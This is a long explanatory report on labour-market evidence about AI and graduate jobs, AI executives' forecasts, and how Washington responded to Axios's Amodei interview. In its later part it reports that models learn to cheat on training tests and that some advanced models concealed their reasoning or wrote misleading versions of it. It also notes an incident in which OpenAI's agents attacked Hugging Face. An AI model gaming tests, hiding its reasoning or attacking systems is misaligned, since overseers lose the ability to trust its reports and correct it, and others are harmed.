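Some graduates seem to be taking worse jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree. The New York Fed reported the same share at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the ADP records, in which base pay in exposed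 jobs has hardly changed, because the salary for a job such as junior programmer can stay the same while fewer graduates get that job.

### Is AI the cause?

ChatGPT's effects on jobs are hard to measure because of when it was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months earlier, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either change could have reduced junior hiring in the same occupations that AI threatens.

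Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The table gives the gap after they adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
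|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring is harder to rule out because exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, so the result depends partly on the starting date. But by November 2022 exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and they have fallen further since. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded.

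Education is the biggest difficulty in attributing the gap to AI. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the last two figures in the table have margins of error that include zero. AI-exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so harm from AI is hard to separate from anything else that has hurt graduates. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is good at what people learn in college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence that AI is the cause.

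The three economists' best evidence that AI is responsible comes from Anthropic's figures on automation and augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people use Claude mostly for automation, with no similar pattern where they use it mostly for augmentation. The association with automation weakened steadily with age. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. Still, in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates." They also note that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

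Others blame the wider job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that hiring is weak across industries, not just in those that employ many young graduates, which suggests a general slowdown. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the latest weak figures to high interest rates and inflation. A general slowdown hurts new graduates, since they most need to be hired. But offices in every industry employ people in AI-exposed jobs, so weakness across industries doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

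New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so they may hire fewer of them. The rise in unemployment was small, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and the study doesn't cover 2026. In the ADP data, remote work accounts for only about three of the 18 points.

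In May 2026, Indeed had over 18% more openings for software engineers than a year earlier, while openings overall were down 4.3%, Axios reported. This points clearly against the warning, because programming is among the things AI does best, and demand for programmers should be falling if AI were simply replacing them. The figure doesn't show how many of those openings were for beginners, though. AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has yet shown how much.

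### The AI companies revise their forecasts

Amodei strengthened his warning in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology," before later softening it. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

By May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei brought up the Jevons paradox at a May 5 press briefing with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. The paradox is named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal power cheaper. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

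This saves jobs only if demand grows too. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, clients must buy ten times as much of it to keep the same number of lawyers employed. Lower prices would create some of that demand, but probably not right away. Amodei recognized this problem, saying that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could cause a "big disruption." Although he had found a reason the jobs warning might turn out wrong, he had not withdrawn it. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology."

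Later in May, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale. Altman said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong." Axios described the two companies as "warring camps," but much of what they said is compatible, because Altman's admission was about what had happened so far and Olah was talking about what could still happen.

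Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, agrees with Altman about the record so far. In July, he published an essay on X arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already noted in January that the company's research was more nuanced than Amodei's warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, set out McCrory's evidence. He found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He thinks this is because AI's abilities are uneven. No occupation in the Labor Department's database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

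McCrory's comparison is least informative about the people Amodei was most worried about, because the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't appear in either group. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

McCrory also made a forecast that is easier to check than Amodei's. He doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in July 2027, "at least not because of AI." Amodei's forecast period will have almost three years left at that point. McCrory accepts that the outcome could be much more extreme if AI begins to automate innovation.

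## What has the column asked of Washington, and has it had any effect there?

VandeHei and Allen have asked more of Washington over time. In May 2025 they wanted Congress to learn about AI, and by November 2026 they wanted someone to force AI companies to put safety first. Politicians have cited the Amodei interview, once in the footnotes of a Senate report, but no law can be traced to the column.

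### A tax and a committee

The interview ended with ideas that VandeHei and Allen had collected from Anthropic and others. Most were about spreading information, such as having the government and AI companies explain which jobs were at risk and having employers teach their staff to use AI. Most members of Congress were "woefully uninformed," they wrote, so a joint committee on AI or formal briefings for all lawmakers "would be a start."

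Amodei himself suggested a "token tax." AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. He proposed that perhaps 3% of this revenue go to the government to be "redistributed in some way." VandeHei and Allen wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected.

The 3% tax would raise $1 trillion only after AI companies had taken in about $33 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. In April 2026 the column put Anthropic's revenue at $30 billion a year. The tax on that would be $900 million, or about $130 for each American who was unemployed in November. Anthropic's revenue had grown thirtyfold in 16 months, so the amount raised could rise quickly.

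But the tax would also collect little from each lost job, because companies that replace workers with AI spend far less on it than they did on wages. If an employer replaces someone earning $60,000 a year with $6,000 worth of AI, the government gets $180, much less than the worker paid in taxes. It would get the same $180 if the employer kept the worker and bought the AI to help her.

### The "AI Marshall Plan"

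On June 25, 2025, Allen opened Axios AM with "An AI Marshall Plan," a column named after the American program that rebuilt Europe after the Second World War. Drawing on talks with scores of executives and officials, he and VandeHei proposed four steps and wrote, "None requires regulation or dramatic shifts."

Abroad, the US would lead an alliance against China, whose members would follow American AI rules and supply materials such as rare earth minerals. The column noted that the alliance would need Canada and Europe, which Trump had been alienating. At home, the federal government would work with states and schools to prepare workers, and the country would build the power plants and data centers AI needs. Scott Rosenberg said this called for a combination of the Marshall Plan, the GI Bill and the New Deal, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of no dramatic shifts. Chief executives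 would pay to train their workers in AI and look for new lines of business that could replace lost jobs.

The remaining step, for Congress, was what VandeHei and Allen called a "kill switch." Several lawmakers and AI experts had suggested a special bipartisan committee of both chambers, like the one that monitored nuclear weapons from the 1940s through the 1970s. Its members would have top-secret clearance and examine language models before companies released them. They would learn the technology well enough to teach their colleagues, warn the public about jobs likely to disappear, and watch for models that might operate outside human control.

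This is the most interesting of the four steps, but the committee could not do what its nickname implies. The nuclear committee oversaw a government program, whereas AI models belong to private companies. Without a law regulating those companies, an AI committee could inspect an unreleased model only if the company agreed, and it could not stop one.

The column also took no position on the main AI question then before Congress, which was whether to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The House had passed the ban. Later in the same newsletter, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said he expected some form of it to survive and argued for "a light touch."

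### Washington in the column

In mid-2025 VandeHei and Allen mostly blamed Washington's inaction on ignorance. Lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it," they wrote in May, and in June they said Congress "shrugs." By December they were describing a deliberate choice. In "Trump bets party, presidency on AI," they wrote that the president had staked his party's future on expanding AI quickly with little regulation. His administration had tried to block state AI rules and, after Congress twice refused to do so, was turning to executive action. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with an influential podcast, told them that catering to Big Tech was a trap for Trump because his core supporters detested it.

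Briefings can help lawmakers who don't understand AI. They do much less about a president who has heard the warnings and disagrees with them.

The next columns were about public opinion of AI. Allen talked to governors of both parties at their annual meeting in Washington for "AI's biggest threats" (February 2026). Most said voters feared what AI would do to children and jobs, and found it creepy. In one poll, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Democratic governors who had championed AI were "in fast retreat." But AI was still not a top issue in the midterm campaigns, and voters trusted neither party to handle it.

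In April, in "We've been warned," VandeHei and Allen wrote that the federal government "requires zero transparency" from AI companies. A Stanford index of how much developers disclose had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Anthropic had withheld Mythos voluntarily, and VandeHei and Allen pointed out that other companies might not. These are good arguments for a disclosure law, but they asked only for "better leadership, collaboration and understanding."

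### "Needs to force them"

"When reality shouts," from November 24, 2026, demanded much more. VandeHei and Allen wanted AI to be "the only topic Congress prioritizes short-term." They wanted the companies to put safety first and help agencies and businesses secure their software. They also asked leaders to discuss AI candidly with the public nearly every day.

The biggest change from 2025 is the demand about safety. According to the column, most leading AI companies would gladly slow down a little and accept government oversight "with teeth" if their rivals did too. But none will go first, it says, so Trump's AI team or the leaders of Congress "needs to force them." In 2023 the pair had argued that this rivalry meant nobody could restrain AI. Their new conclusion is sounder, because a company wouldn't fall behind its rivals by slowing down if the same rule bound them all.

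A US law would not bind Chinese companies, though, and VandeHei and Allen no longer mentioned China. They also didn't say who would write the safety standards or what the standards would require.

Part of their evidence was Madison Mills's report on worried lab employees, which Allen (2026) ran in *AI employees sound alarm*. Mills's sources described two technical problems. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and models get better at cheating on those tests as they improve. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but some of the most advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or written a misleading version of it.

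Both problems make the column's plan harder to carry out. VandeHei and Allen asked for "verifiable" safety standards, but a standard is verifiable only if the tests can be trusted, and Mills's sources were losing trust in the tests. Mills also reported a debate about keeping the strongest models for use inside the companies. The committee that the column proposed in 2025 would have examined models before release, so it might never have seen models kept for internal use.

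### Who cited the interview?

A week after the interview, Allen led his newsletter with a column saying that it had "ignited a national conversation" that included Barack Obama and Trump's AI czar, the investor David Sacks. That claim was fair. On May 30, Obama recommended two articles to his nearly 130 million followers, the first being the Axios interview, according to *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025). Sacks attacked Obama's warning as part of a push for global control of AI, which he called "the most Orwellian future imaginable," Benzinga reported. Bannon and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had discussed Amodei's warning on their shows the day it appeared, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025).

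The interview gave these people an alarming number from someone who builds the technology, but as far as anyone can tell, it did not change their minds. Obama had already said in 2023 that "we are going to have to think about jobs and the economy differently," in a podcast interview summarized in Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*. Bannon was one of the column's own sources.

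The clearest official citation is in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), written by the staff of Bernie Sanders, the committee's top member on the Democratic side. The report repeats Amodei's figures, and a footnote gives the column's title and both writers' names. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) then covered the report as an exclusive.

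Sanders's staff reached the report's main finding separately from the interview. They asked ChatGPT which tasks in the government's list of occupations AI and automation could perform, and concluded that nearly 100 million US jobs could disappear within ten years, though they acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen." Their remedies included a 32-hour week, stronger unions and a "robot tax" on large corporations. Like Amodei's token tax, the robot tax would raise money for people harmed by AI, but it is aimed at large corporations generally, not only at companies that sell AI.

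### Bills but no laws

The interview's closest link to legislation is a bill that Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on November 5, 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The two senators cited Amodei's warning "and other forecasts" as the impetus, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025).

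*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), the official announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, names neither Amodei nor Axios. In it, Hawley says that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years. That range is plainly Amodei's, but Hawley attributes it to "experts" and presents one executive's personal judgment as a projection.

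The interview probably helped the senators make their case, but it is less likely that they acted only because of it. In June 2025 the column had called Warner one of the few urgent voices on AI in Congress, and he was already asking for more money for worker training. The Senate sent the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) to the HELP Committee, and there is no sign that it has become law.

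Senator Mark Warner introduced a milder bill with the Republican Ted Budd in April 2026. Under their Workforce Transparency Act, companies could choose to give the Labor Department anonymized data on which tasks people use AI for. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support it, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office. Of all the bills, this one is closest to an idea in the interview column, where Amodei said he hoped other companies would follow Anthropic in publishing data on how workers use their models. But Anthropic can press that idea on senators directly, so the resemblance is little evidence of Axios's influence.

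Bills that collect data are easy to support because senators can want better figures whether or not they expect mass unemployment. The sponsors of another such bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, argued that policymakers needed data instead of speculation, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce* (2026). At a hearing on July 29, 2026, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jim Banks, said there was "no shortage of doom-and-gloom predictions" about mass displacement, but that it had not begun to happen. In remarks published by his office (2026), he accepted that entry-level hiring was somewhat weaker and that AI was one of several causes. His view is close to what the employment data show.

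None of these bills would create the token tax or the special committee. Eleven months after the interview, Sanders was still complaining of "minimal, minimal discussion" of AI in Congress, in a *New York Times* interview quoted by CleanTechnica (2026). In November 2026 VandeHei and Allen wrote that there was "no mechanism or urgency" to bring the right people together, which they had wanted the committee to do.

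### The case for light regulation

The administration has consistently argued that AI will make workers more productive rather than replace them. It also expects jobs in construction, manufacturing and energy as companies build data centers and the power plants to run them. In February 2025, before the interview, Vice President Vance promised to "always center American workers" in AI policy and predicted higher wages. Above all, the administration fears that regulation would let China overtake the US.

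The evidence on jobs so far supports waiting. Unemployment is no higher than when Amodei spoke, and a Congress that had rebuilt the tax system in 2025 to prepare for 20% unemployment would have acted too early. Thune offered a more general reason for restraint. When Axios asked him how Congress could know which policies would work in 2035, he replied, "I don't think you can." That uncertainty is a good reason for Congress not to write detailed rules, but it is equally a reason not to bar the states from making any rules for ten years.

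In September 2026 Trump went much further and called the danger a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) quotes posts in which he described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped AI alarm with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for* (Shalev, 2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them.

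Sacks, who had by then left his White House job but still advised Trump, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had immediately set it off. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated." He and the other hosts of the "All-In" podcast also connected the campaign to the election season and growing competition from open-source AI.

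The point about competition is a serious one, because strict rules could protect large AI companies from smaller developers that give their models away. Lawmakers should read any bill the companies support with this in mind. But the point is hard to reconcile with Trump's argument, since the same rules can't easily both bankrupt the leading companies and shield them from competition. Trump's question also has a fairly simple answer: a company may want to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. Basu reports no evidence that anyone coordinated the warnings, and "hoax" is a poor description of a danger that had partly materialized in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

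### What else got Washington's attention?

Even on jobs, the column's effect is hard to separate from Amodei's own. He repeated his warning on CNN and, as Fortune (2026) noted, in his January 2026 essay, so senators would have come across it without reading Axios. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that within weeks of the interview he also published an op-ed opposing the ban on state AI laws and asking for a federal transparency standard. That request was more specific than anything in the column. In June 2026, on the eve of a Senate Banking Committee hearing about AI, Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, PBS (2026) reported.

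Events influenced Washington's approach to AI safety far more than the column did. In June 2025, VandeHei and Allen suggested that someone with security clearance inspect models before release, but Washington did not take up the idea. Mythos then showed its skill at finding software flaws. In May 2026, the White House began to consider reviewing powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

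Trump watered down the plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long and could let China catch up (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). This is good evidence of influence, because people with direct access to the president objected to a specific policy and the policy then changed. No comparable evidence is known for "Behind the Curtain."

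The same goes for November 2026. VandeHei and Allen reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force was "scrambling" to understand the risk of cyberattacks while it assessed near-daily reports of possible breaches. Trump had also just replaced his national cyber director with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, who knew the subject better. The outages and suspected breaches are enough to explain the scramble without the column's influence.

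The column could still have influence that outsiders can't see. Officials read Axios, and VandeHei and Allen say that Trump's top cyber officials "privately agree with us" that the country needs fast, bipartisan action. Even if they do, they may have held that view before reading the column. People who have failed to persuade the president in private also have a reason to share their views with two widely read columnists, in which case "Behind the Curtain" would mainly be relaying their argument to the White House.
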